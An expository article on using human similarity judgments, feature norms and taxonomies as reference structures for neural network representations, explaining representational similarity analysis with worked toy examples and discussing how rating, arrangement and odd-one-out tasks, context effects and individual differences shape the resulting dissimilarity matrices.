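# Human similarity judgments as the reference for neural network representations

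## Comparing a network's similarities with people's

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers can't look up how the trained network represents a dog, because nothing in it is labeled "dog". But they can check whether a picture of a dog produces nearly the same numbers as a picture of a wolf and very different numbers from a picture of a truck. People can also judge how alike dogs, wolves and trucks are, so researchers can measure how well the network's pattern of similarities agrees with people's.

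The reference geometry, or target structure, is the pattern against which a researcher scores a network. A human reference comes from people's similarity ratings, the features they list for concepts or the taxonomies they draw up. A physical reference comes from measurements of the things themselves, such as the wavelengths of lights or the distances between towns on a map.

Researchers usually do the scoring with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* because neuroscience had no easy way to compare brain recordings, measurements of behaviour and computational models. *The topology of representational geometry* reports over 3,300 citations of their article. The core of the procedure is older. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational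 models*, notes that Laakso and Cottrell compared neural networks with one another in much the same way in 2000, and he traces the approach back to the mathematical psychology of the 1960s and 1970s.

### Activations and dissimilarity matrices

When a network processes an image, each unit takes on a value, called its activation. The activations of all the units in one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. A layer of 500 units gives a vector of 500 numbers for each image, which can be thought of as a point in a 500-dimensional space. In *Representational geometry* (2013), Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain region in the same way, with neurons in place of units, and hold that the arrangement of the points defines the nature of the representation.

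Suppose a network has four units, and their activations are (4, 3, 1, 0) for a dog, (3, 4, 1, 0) for a wolf, (4, 1, 3, 0) for a salmon and (0, 1, 4, 3) for a truck. A common measure of the difference between two of these vectors is 1 minus their correlation. It is 0 when the vectors rise and fall together perfectly, 1 when they have no linear relation, and 2 when one rises exactly as the other falls.

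The vectors for the dog and the wolf each have a mean of 2, and subtracting it leaves (2, 1, −1, −2) and (1, 2, −1, −2). Multiplying these unit by unit and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 9. The squared values in each centered vector sum to 10, so the correlation is 9/10, or 0.9, and the dissimilarity is 0.1. The same steps for the dog and the truck give a correlation of −0.9 and a dissimilarity of 1.9.

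A dissimilarity matrix, often called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), is a table of this number for every pair of items in a set, with a row and a column for each item. The diagonal is all zeros because an item does not differ from itself, and the two halves mirror each other because the dog differs from the wolf exactly as much as the wolf differs from the dog. For *n* items, that leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers, one for each pair. Four items give six pairs, and the 96 images in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, half of them of animate things and half of inanimate ones, give 4,560. Each layer of a network has its own matrix because its activations differ from those of other layers. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* computes a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for every layer of every trained network, using 100 images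 from each of ten categories.

The result depends on which measure of difference is used. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall strength of a response. If the dog's four activations all doubled, to (8, 6, 2, 0), the dog would still be 0.1 from the wolf by the correlation measure, but the straight-line distance between them would grow from about 1.4 to about 5.5. In software such as *THINGSvision*, a toolbox for extracting activations from deep networks, the user chooses the measure.

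### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates two dissimilarity matrices for the same items, pair by pair. Here, one matrix comes from comparing the network's vectors with each other, and the other comes from people's similarity judgments. Researchers collect these judgments in several ways, including ratings, arrangements and choices, all of which can produce a matrix of the same form.

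Suppose people have judged the same four items, and their judgments rank the six pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6). The human ranks in this table are invented, as are the network's activations.

| Pair | Network dissimilarity | Network rank | Human rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog–salmon | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| wolf–salmon | 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
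| dog–truck | 1.9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| wolf–truck | 1.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| salmon–truck | 1.3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It equals 1 − 6*D*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *m* is the number of pairs and *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here *m* is 6 and *D* is 10, so the score is 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71. A score of 1 would mean that the network and the people rank the pairs identically, and −1 would mean that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Researchers often prefer ranks to raw values when they have no reason to expect a straight-line relation between the two sets of numbers. A rating of 5 on a seven-point scale and a correlation distance of 1.3 share no unit, but ratings and distances can each be used to rank pairs by similarity.

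The score of 0.71 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the agreement comes from the truck being unlike the three animals. If the truck keeps its place, there are five ways to shuffle the names of the dog, the wolf and the salmon in the network's matrix. Four of them score at least as high as the correct labels, and one reaches 0.89. A standard significance test in RSA uses the same principle. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it, the researcher shuffles the item labels at random many times and checks how often the shuffled labels score as well as the real ones. Four items allow 24 labellings, and five of them, including the correct one, score at least 0.71. That is about one in five, far too many to rule out luck.

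Using more items makes a high correlation much less likely to arise by chance, but the correlation can still depend on a single coarse division. If half the images show animals and half show vehicles, a network that separates the two groups but represents no finer differences can still correlate fairly well with people's judgments. The score combines thousands of pairs into one number, so it does not show which pairs produced the correlation.

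Because RSA works with pairs of items, nobody has to match the parts of one system to the parts of the other. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had brains in mind, where it is hard to decide which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron, or to which small volume of tissue in a brain scan. Kriegeskorte compares the fine detail of neural activity to fingerprints, which differ from person to person although the fingers serve the same function. The advantage is greater with similarity judgments, because they have no parts to match. When someone rates a dog and a wolf as very alike, the rating fills one cell of a matrix but doesn't provide a vector for either animal.

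Human similarity judgments differ from brain recordings as a reference, even when both come from people who looked at the same pictures. Kriegeskorte and Kievit compare judgments with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain, toward the back, that responds to objects. Both the judgments and the brain activity separate animate from inanimate things, and faces from bodies. The judgments also strongly separate humans from other animals, and natural from man-made objects, but these two divisions are not very pronounced in the brain activity. A network could therefore become more similar to one reference while becoming less similar to the other.

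### Second-order resemblance

The idea behind RSA comes from *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970), in which the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked in what sense a mental state could correspond to the object it represents. They defined the correspondence as one between the relations among external objects and the relations among the internal representations of those objects. This definition doesn't require a mental state to resemble its object, as a very old answer does if taken literally. The brain state of someone thinking of a square is presumably not square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light.

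They called this second-order isomorphism. In mathematics an isomorphism is an exact match of structure, but the matches found in practice are matters of degree, so "second-order resemblance" is a safer name. It means that the relations among a system's states resemble the relations among some other set of items, without any resemblance between individual states and individual items. In the four-unit network, the dog's numbers (4, 3, 1, 0) are close to the wolf's and far from the truck's. Any resemblance lies in those distances, since the numbers themselves are not dog-like.

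To test the idea, Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge how similar fifteen US states were in shape, pair by pair. In one condition, people were given only the states' names and had to imagine the outlines. In the other, they saw the outlines drawn. Shepard and Chipman then applied multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them fit the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. Different people's maps looked much alike. The maps for imagined and drawn shapes were also very nearly the same, and states with similar elongation and outline were near each other.

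The definition concerns relations among external objects, in this case the outlines of states as a cartographer would measure them, but the data were people's similarity judgments of imagined shapes and of pictured shapes. The close match between the two sets of judgments is good evidence that imagining a shape and seeing it involve similar relations. The link to the outlines themselves was looser, and depended on looking at the maps and finding that they made geometric sense. Human judgments therefore stood in for the objects from the start. Researchers who now correlate a network's matrix with people's ratings still use human judgments as the reference, but compare them with the network's activations instead of with imagined shapes.

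In 1973 Shepard and Gregory Cermak ran an experiment that fit Shepard's definition more closely. They generated closed outlines from a formula, so they knew in advance how far apart any two outlines were in the formula's parameters. People's similarity judgments followed those distances closely. The distances did not depend on human opinion, except through the experimenters' choice of formula.

### Network, people and world

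Three relations are in play, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

When the reference is human, RSA measures how closely a trained network's ranking of pairs by similarity matches a group of people's ranking of the same pairs. A high score is interesting to a psychologist who wants a model of human judgment, whether or not those judgments are accurate.

The people-to-world relation is how closely people's similarity judgments follow measurable relations among the things they judge. It is a subject for the study of perception and thought, and doesn't involve a network. In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (1994) made the ambitious suggestion that minds that evolved in this universe may reflect its general principles in principles of their own, provided the mental principles are described in the right abstract spaces. If he is right,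 a human reference also measures the world indirectly, at least in the domains that mattered to survival.

The network-to-world relation concerns whether the network's similarities follow measured relations among the things, and a researcher can test it without collecting human judgments. For the four items, weight can serve as the physical reference. Suppose the dog weighs 30 kilograms, the wolf 40, the salmon 5 and the truck 10,000, and let the dissimilarity of two items be the difference between their weights. In the order of the table, the six pairs then rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6. The network's Spearman correlation with this ranking is 0.83, and the people's is 0.89. The toy network thus agrees better with the weights than with the human judgments, where its correlation was 0.71. This doesn't show that the network has learned about weight, because most of the agreement again comes from the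 pairs that include the truck.

Weight was also an arbitrary choice. The time since two animals last shared an ancestor is just as physical, but on that measure the dog and the wolf are equally far from the salmon, and the measure doesn't apply to the truck. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call similarity "inherently subjective" because any two different objects share some properties and not others, so judging their similarity involves selecting properties and weighting them. There are as many possible dissimilarity matrices as there are things to measure and ways to combine the measurements, so somebody has to choose which one to use.

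This partly explains why human references are so attractive. People have already done the selecting and weighting, and they can do it for items that no instrument measures, such as justice and mercy. But because the selection is theirs, a network's agreement with it may come from the things being compared, from human habits of grouping them, or from both.

### Why a match might be evidence of content

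Researchers mostly care about these scores because they want to know what a network's internal states are about. Philosophers call this a state's content, and it determines when the state is accurate or mistaken. A state with the content "there is a dog here" is accurate when there is a dog and mistaken when there is only a wolf.

A network's pattern of similarities is a natural place to look for content. A single activation vector is just a list of numbers, and a different network trained on the same task would produce a different list. The relations among the vectors are more likely to be shared, and they affect what the network does. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that when items lie close together in a representation, later stages of processing can easily group them and ignore their differences. If the dog and wolf vectors nearly coincide, the network will tend to treat wolves as it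 treats dogs. Kriegeskorte suggests that comparing dissimilarity matrices is, intuitively, a way to compare the information represented rather than the activity patterns that carry it. On this view, if a network's similarities match people's, its states divide up the items as human concepts do, which seems to be a reason to credit it with similar content.

Philosophers have made a related proposal without referring to networks. As Shea presents it in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Ruth Millikan's theory is that the basic representing relation is an isomorphism between a system of representations and the things they represent. She adds an account of purpose to explain how a representation can be wrong. Shea asks whether the isomorphism really explains anything in her theory. Theories of content differ over how much structure can contribute and what else is required, but any attempt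 to infer content directly from a matrix has difficulty accounting for error.

Information, in the sense that neuroscientists usually measure, cannot be mistaken. Kriegeskorte and Kievit define represented information as the statistical dependence between stimuli and responses, which covers any difference between stimuli that someone could in principle decode from the activity. They note that by this standard the retina already has all the visual information that any part of the brain has. For a state to have content, however, it must be possible for the state to be mistaken. Suppose a wolf in fog produces exactly the vector (4, 3, 1, 0), which the network normally produces for a dog. The state might be about dogs, in which case it is mistaken, or about dog-like outlines, in which case it is accurate. The dissimilarity matrix is the same either way.

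## How people's similarity judgments become a reference

The comparison of dog, wolf, salmon and truck used invented human ranks. Real ranks come from experiments in which people might circle a number on a scale or drag a picture across a screen. Researchers then calculate a dissimilarity matrix from the responses. Both the task and the calculation affect the matrix, so they also affect a network's score.

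### Rating pairs of items

The conventional method is to show people two items and ask them to rate how similar they are. In *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, Corter (1987) gave students booklets with pairs of ellipses, one pair to a page in random order, and asked them to rate the visual similarity of each pair on a nine-point scale. Each student rated all 66 pairs of twelve ellipses, which fills a whole similarity matrix. Averaging over students gives one number per pair, and subtracting it from 9 gives a dissimilarity, so a mean rating of 6.5 becomes 2.5. Because RSA usually compares ranks, any other conversion that reverses the order would give the same score.

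The method becomes impractical as the set grows. At ten seconds a pair, the 4,560 pairs from 96 photographs would take nearly 13 hours. A set of 1,854 objects has 1,717,731 pairs, which would take one person more than six months without a break.

Ratings are also comparable only if people use the numbers in the same way, and one person's 6 may be another's 8. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, avoided the scale by showing people two pairs at a time and asking which pair was more alike. Each answer puts two pairs in order, which is the kind of information a rank correlation uses, but ranking thousands of pairs takes many answers.

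### Arranging items on a screen

In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) collected dissimilarity judgments for all 4,560 pairs of 96 photographs from 16 observers, in an hour each. They used multi-arrangement, in which an observer drags pictures around a circular arena on a computer screen, placing similar ones close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Moving one picture changes its distance to all the others, so a single movement conveys many judgments. The researchers gave the instruction "Please arrange these objects according to their similarity" and deliberately did not say which properties to judge by.

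On the first trial, the observer arranges all 96 pictures. The program measures the straight-line distance between each pair of pictures and divides it by the diameter of the arena. Small distances are the least reliable, because a slight misplacement matters more when two pictures nearly touch. For the next trial, the program picks a subset of pictures that should improve the estimates with the largest expected error, and repeats this until the hour is up.

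Observers spread each subset over the whole arena, so two pictures end up farther apart in a smaller subset. A dog and a wolf might be 0.05 of the arena's diameter apart among all 96 pictures and 0.4 apart among ten animals. If distances in the ten-animal trial are about five times the overall average for the same pairs, dividing by five brings 0.4 down to 0.08, which can be averaged with 0.05. The program repeats this rescaling for all the trials until the numbers settle, then averages each pair's distances across trials. Averaging over observers gives the final matrix.

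A flat screen limits the similarity judgments that one arrangement can express. An arrangement of 96 pictures has only 192 coordinates, which determine all 4,560 distances. The distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two items can't exceed the length of a detour through a third. Similarity judgments need not obey this rule. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave an example in which Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. An arrangement can't place Cuba very close to both Jamaica and Russia while keeping those two far apart. Later trials loosen the restriction because an observer can judge by geography in one subset and politics in another, but the first arrangement forces a compromise.

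### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items (a triplet) and picks the one least like the other two, which also means choosing the pair that belongs together. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.70 million such choices in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. The choices came from 12,340 people, who judged photographs of 1,854 objects online. Researchers now test networks on the same triplets.

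The responses cover fewer than one in 200 of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets. If the trials were spread evenly, each pair of objects would appear about eight times, with eight different third objects out of a possible 1,852. A matrix of raw counts would be very noisy, so researchers fit a model to fill it in.

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, introduced the model, called the sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object *i* a vector xᵢ, a list of numbers that are all zero or positive. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, written xᵢ·xⱼ: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. When a person sees objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the chance that *i* and *j* stay together is

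exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where exp is the exponential function. The fitting procedure looks for vectors that make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of all the entries. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept the 49 that didn't shrink away, and the median object had a value above zero on only 14 of them. With the larger dataset, Hebart and colleagues arrived at 66. Many of the dimensions are easy to name by looking at the objects that score highest on them, such as "animal-related" or "colorful".

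Suppose there were only three dimensions, for animals, water and vehicles, and the vectors were (1.5, 0, 0) for both the dog and the wolf, (1, 1, 0) for the salmon, (0, 1, 1) for a canoe and (0, 0, 2) for the truck. The dot product of the dog and the salmon is 1.5, and exp(1.5) is about 4.48. The chance that the dog and the salmon stay together also depends on the third object.

| Third object | Term for dog–salmon | Terms for the other two pairs | Chance that dog and salmon stay together |
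|---|---|---|---|
| canoe | 4.48 | 1.00 and 2.72 | 0.55 |
| truck | 4.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.69 |
| wolf | 4.48 | 9.49 and 4.48 | 0.24 |

To get one number for the matrix, the researcher averages the chance over all the third objects. Here the average is 0.49, so the dissimilarity between the dog and the salmon is 0.51.

Most cells of such a matrix come largely from the model, so its accuracy matters. Zheng and colleagues measured similarities directly for 48 of the objects by collecting every possible triplet of them, then refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of the 48. Its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones, which is strong evidence that the model can fill in pairs it has no data on. The dimensions might still be products of the fitting procedure. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* describes a test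 of this in which 21 people who knew nothing of the model rated 20 videos of actions on its 28 dimensions. A similarity matrix computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the model's. This suggests that people can use the dimensions, but it doesn't prove that people used them to make the original choices.

### Direction and difference

A dissimilarity matrix gives each pair of items one value regardless of their order, but Tversky showed that order can affect people's similarity judgments. Of 69 Israeli students he asked, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse. He then had two groups rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first. Errors in recognizing letters were also asymmetric. When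 letters flashed on a screen for about a millisecond, people were more likely to mistake a letter such as F for one that contained it, such as E (17.1% of trials), than to make the opposite mistake (12.4%).

Tversky explained this with what he called the contrast model. It treats objects as sets of features instead of points in a space. If *A* and *B* are the feature sets of objects *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

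θf(*A* ∩ *B*) − αf(*A* − *B*) − βf(*B* − *A*)

The first term measures the features the objects share, the second measures those that only *a* has, and the third measures those that only *b* has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People asked how similar *a* is to *b* focus on *a*, so α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share 4 features, North Korea has 2 of its own and China has 6, all equally salient. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 1.2 = 1.8, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.4 = 0.6.

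SPoSE assumes that only shared features count. Its dot product is a graded version of the formula with α and β both set to 0. A dimension can add to the similarity of two objects if both have it, but it can never subtract from it. Differences matter only indirectly, when some other pair in the triplet shares more.

Treating similarity as symmetric probably loses little for pictures of everyday objects. In Tversky's model, the asymmetry disappears when people judge how similar two things are *to each other*, because the weights α and β are then equal, and he accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. Arranging pictures and picking the odd one out give people no way to express a direction.

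Subtracting a similarity rating from the top of the scale to get a dissimilarity is usually harmless too. When Tversky collected separate ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries, the two sets of ratings correlated at −0.98. The exceptions involve things that people know a lot about. In one group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, while 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair. People seem to give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and the two Germanys had many shared features and many distinctive ones.

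### The other items in view

Context is a more serious problem for giving each pair a single similarity score. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. He argued that people sort the items they see into groups and give more weight to whatever property defines those groups. On this account, people first grouped Hungary with Poland as communist countries, which left Sweden to match with Austria, but with Norway in the set they grouped Sweden with Norway as Scandinavian, which left Hungary.

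No fixed set of similarities can produce this result under a choice rule like the one in SPoSE. If each country's share were proportional to the exponential of its similarity to Austria, replacing Poland with Norway would not change the ratio between Sweden's share and Hungary's. The ratio instead went from about 4 to 3 in Sweden's favor to more than 4 to 1 in Hungary's. But Austria is an extreme case. The average shift over all 20 sets of countries was 9 percentage points.

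Ratings of a pair also depend on the other pairs in the list. Tversky had people rate the similarity of neighboring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. On average, they rated the same pairs as more similar when the list included both European and American pairs than when all the pairs were from one continent. Being European adds little to the similarity of two countries when every country in the list is European, but it adds more when the list also includes American countries.

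Experiments have not supported one suspected context effect. Carol Krumhansl proposed that distances stretch in crowded regions of a similarity space, so that adding near-copies of an item would make it seem less like everything else. Psychologists could then have kept a geometric model and still explained many of Tversky's findings. But the earlier evidence for this effect came from reanalyses of old data. When Corter added near-copies of chosen items in three rating experiments, the ratings showed no such effect.

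Each collection method gives people a different context for judging similarity. Someone rating pairs has the earlier pairs in mind, someone arranging pictures starts with all of them in view, and someone picking the odd one out sees a single extra item. Hebart and colleagues argue that with a broad set of objects, the odd-one-out task gives a principled measure of similarity independent of context. Averaging over third objects removes dependence on any particular one, but the result still depends on the set. In the example above, the dog and the salmon have an average similarity of 0.49 over the canoe, the truck and the wolf, but 0.62 without the wolf. Adding more animals to the set would lower the measured similarity of any two animals, even if every vector stayed the same.

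Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, tried to model context instead of averaging over it. They took image vectors from several networks and computed the similarity of two images as xᵢᵀA₍c₎xⱼ, where A₍c₎ is a table of weights determined by a third image, the context *c*. With neutral weights this is the ordinary dot product, but a context can strengthen some directions in the space and weaken others. In one example, the images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, it picks the canoe, as people did. Adding context improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15%.

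The human data behind this result came from a slightly different task. People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with one the person had passed over. So the people who kept the dog and the horse-cart together had actually judged that both resembled the deer. The improvement shows that changing the standard of comparison changes which features count. It is weaker evidence about how a deer affects judgments when it is merely in view.

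### Similar in what respect?

Before the experiments on context, the philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued that calling two things similar means nothing until someone says in what respect. Once the respect is given, the word "similar" seems to add nothing. For example, saying that John and Bill are similar in being keen chess players just means that they are both keen chess players. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took this argument seriously because similarity judgments are flexible. They cite an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much less alike when given no context than when they thought of both as pets.

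Medin and colleagues argue that the act of comparing two things determines the respects in which people judge them similar. Nobody can recall everything they know about England and the United States, so someone comparing them might start with a property of one, such as English soccer, and check whether it applies to the other, remembering that the American team once qualified for the World Cup. People also have to line up the parts of what they compare. If one man wears a striped shirt and another wears a plain shirt with striped trousers, it isn't obvious whether the stripes count as a match. Medin and colleagues conclude that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary, because these processes follow regular patterns. They add that a judgment usually combines many properties, so a list of respects can't fully explain similarity without an account of how people combine them.

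This is a good defense of similarity as a subject for psychology, but it makes a matrix harder to interpret. If the respects arise in the comparison, they can differ from cell to cell. The number for dog and wolf may reflect ancestry and shape, while the number for dog and truck may reflect little more than the difference between living and non-living things, and the matrix doesn't record which respects were used. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* that knowing a dog is more similar to a cow than to a car doesn't show whether the reason is animacy, naturalness, size or shape. Methods such as theirs and SPoSE look for dimensions that would reproduce the whole pattern of similarities, which is an indirect way of recovering the respects.

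Names are one source of the respects in which people judge things to be similar. Zettersten, Suffill and Lupyan (2020), in *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity*, used shapes that earlier work had calibrated to be equally far apart perceptually. People were more likely to group two of these shapes together if the shapes shared a name. In a second experiment, people could more easily tell shapes apart from other images when the shapes were easy to name. The conclusion depends on the calibration, because shapes that share a name might also look slightly more alike than the calibration implies. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment that changes the wording instead of the shapes. Young children who hear "See this wug? Can you find another wug?" choose by shape more often than children who are asked only to find another one.

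Language may still influence the reference when labels are left out, because someone who sees a salmon and a trout can think "fish" without reading the word. The people who made the THINGS choices saw photographs without captions, but the researchers had selected the 1,854 objects partly because they have names in American English.

### Whose similarities?

Researchers usually average people's judgments before comparing them with a network, but the average can misrepresent everyone who contributed to it. If half the observers arrange pictures by shape and half by category, the average matrix will combine shape and category in a way that none of them did. In Mur and colleagues' study, one observer arranged the pictures by shape, and that observer's matrix was closer to simple models of image features than to the other observers' matrices. Nearly all the observers' matrices correlated with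 each other more than expected by chance, but the average correlation between two people was only about 0.32.

Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness or indecision, and some from real differences of opinion. Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate them. For the THINGS data, Hebart and colleagues estimate a noise ceiling of about 68% from different people's answers to the same triplets, compared with 33% for random guessing. When they showed people the same triplet twice, the figure rose to 86%. This is an upper bound, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their answers. Even so, much of the disagreement treated as noise in a group ceiling seems to come from stable differences between individuals. A network that copied one person perfectly would generally score below the ceiling, because that person disagrees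 with the majority on many triplets.

People's similarity judgments differ even for very ordinary concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each of 1,799 people one target, either an animal such as a finch or an American politician. Each person answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" twice, and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into clusters. The method favors fewer clusters unless the data support more, and it allows for the 12% inconsistency. With about 100 people per concept, it found between 5 and 13 clusters for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. Extrapolating to the wider population, the researchers estimate that common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different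 variants.

Most people don't notice this. Participants guessed that about two-thirds of the others agreed with them, but the actual share ranged from almost none to about 80%, depending on the question.

Marti and colleagues also report that average agreement between people was 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, which they take to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures are hard to interpret because 33% can't be a simple percentage of matching answers. With two possible answers, people flipping coins would agree half the time, and average agreement within a large group can't fall much below that. The clusters are better evidence, though their number depends on the 88% consistency figure. If some participants repeated answers from memory, their true consistency was lower and the number of clusters is probably too high. A second experiment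 supports the general finding. A thousand people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but not on whether they are graceful, and clustering the answers gave between 6 and 11 groups for the animals.

These experiments also test particular groups of people. Tversky tested Israeli college students, and Mur and colleagues tested 16 volunteers with a mean age of 28. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers on abstract concepts, criticizes the field for assuming that the average responses of young adults hold for everyone. Experts and novices, and people from different cultures, are known to classify living things differently. Testing more people from the same group makes the average more precise but doesn't show whether it holds for other groups.

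### Judgments and visual cortex

If similarity judgments simply reflected distances in a perceptual representation, asking people for them would be a cheap substitute for scanning their brains. Mur and colleagues tested this with the inferior temporal cortex, the object-responsive region whose activity patterns Kriegeskorte and Kievit compared with judgments. Mur's team compared the average dissimilarity matrix from the 16 observers with one from existing scans of four other people who had looked at the same 96 photographs.

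| Pairs of photographs | Spearman correlation between brain and judgments |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.39 |
| Both animate | 0.34 |
| Both inanimate | 0.19 |
| One animate, one inanimate | −0.16 |

The first three correlations are far above what shuffled labels produce. The inferior temporal cortex matched the judgments better than any other brain region or computational model that Mur and colleagues tried. Early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, had no significant correlation with them. The judgments therefore reflect something in the inferior temporal cortex. The agreement holds among animate pairs and among inanimate pairs, so it doesn't come only from separating animals from objects. Among pairs that cross that division, though, the brain data don't help predict which ones people will call most different.

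The observers' accounts help explain why some divisions, such as the one between humans and other animals, are stronger in the judgments than in the brain data. Fifteen of the 16 said afterwards that they had arranged the pictures by semantic category, and most said they had used shape and color within the categories. Mur and colleagues also compared the human data with recordings from the same region in two monkeys. The human and monkey brain data resembled each other more than either resembled the human judgments.

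The size of these correlations calls for caution, because different people provided the scans and the judgments, and Mur and colleagues did not correct for noise, which lowers correlations. The tasks were also very different. In the scanner, each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds while the person watched for a change in the color of a small cross, whereas the observers had an hour to think about their arrangements. But noise and differences between people can't easily explain why the monkey data, which came from a different recording technique, matched the human scans better than the human judgments did. The most natural reading is that people start from something like the visual representation and add distinctions that matter to them.

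Researchers can measure perceptual distances without asking people for similarity judgments, so participants don't have to decide what "similar" means. *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* describes an experiment in which 16 people searched arrays of pictures for the one that differed and pressed a key to show which side it was on. The more alike two objects look, the longer the search takes, so the reciprocal of the response time serves as the distance between them.

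For many purposes, however, researchers want the added distinctions. A person who groups a hammer with a saw rather than with a branch of the same shape is using concepts, and a reference without those distinctions would be a poor test of whether a network has those concepts. On this view, similarity judgments are still the best record of the concepts people use, and their mismatch with visual cortex is an advantage.

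Zheng and colleagues offer some support for this. Their SPoSE embedding, fitted only to odd-one-out choices, also predicted other behavior. It assigned objects to the right one of 23 categories 85% of the time, correlated at about 0.55 with people's ratings of how typical objects are of their categories, and predicted well which features other people list for them. Choices that reflected only the peculiarities of one task shouldn't have carried over to these tests. But vectors computed from large collections of text, without any similarity judgments, did about as well on all three tests when they had enough dimensions. They were much worse at predicting similarity. For the 48 objects with complete data, the best of them correlated with people's similarities at 0.39, compared with 0.90 for SPoSE.

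## Feature norms and taxonomies as references

The features that people list for an object, which SPoSE predicted well, can also serve as a reference, and so can a taxonomy. Neither requires researchers to collect similarity judgments, but they have to decide how to turn a feature list or a tree into distances.

### Collecting feature norms

Feature norms are tables of the features people list for concepts, with the number of people who listed each one. Ken McRae and colleagues published the most widely used set in 2005, with features from about 725 people for 541 concepts, such as dog and chair. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) covers 638 concepts, most of them also in McRae's set. Researchers have also collected norms in many other languages, and from children, older adults and blind people, as *Semantic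 properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* documents.

For the CSLB norms, 123 speakers of British English listed features of words online. They gave at least five features for each word and wrote each feature by picking a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of" or a blank for anything else) and completing it. Thirty people saw each word.

The raw answers need a lot of tidying because people phrase the same idea in different ways. Software removed words such as "really" and split compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". The researchers then merged synonyms by hand, such as "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric", which came from different people and so suggested that they all meant the same feature. These decisions affect the distances, since two concepts share a feature only if it has the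 same label in both lists.

In a partly processed feature list for the turtle, 23 of the 30 participants wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims and 10 that it is a reptile, while only three mentioned its beak. Two participants are counted under "has head", but both also have an entry for "small head", so the software probably created the shorter feature by splitting the longer one.

McRae and colleagues kept a feature only if at least five of 30 people had listed it. The CSLB norms include any feature that at least two people listed, so users can choose their own cutoff. Like averaged similarity judgments, the pooled lists may not fit any one person. *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning* lists both "tastes bland" and "tastes good" among the McRae features for celery.

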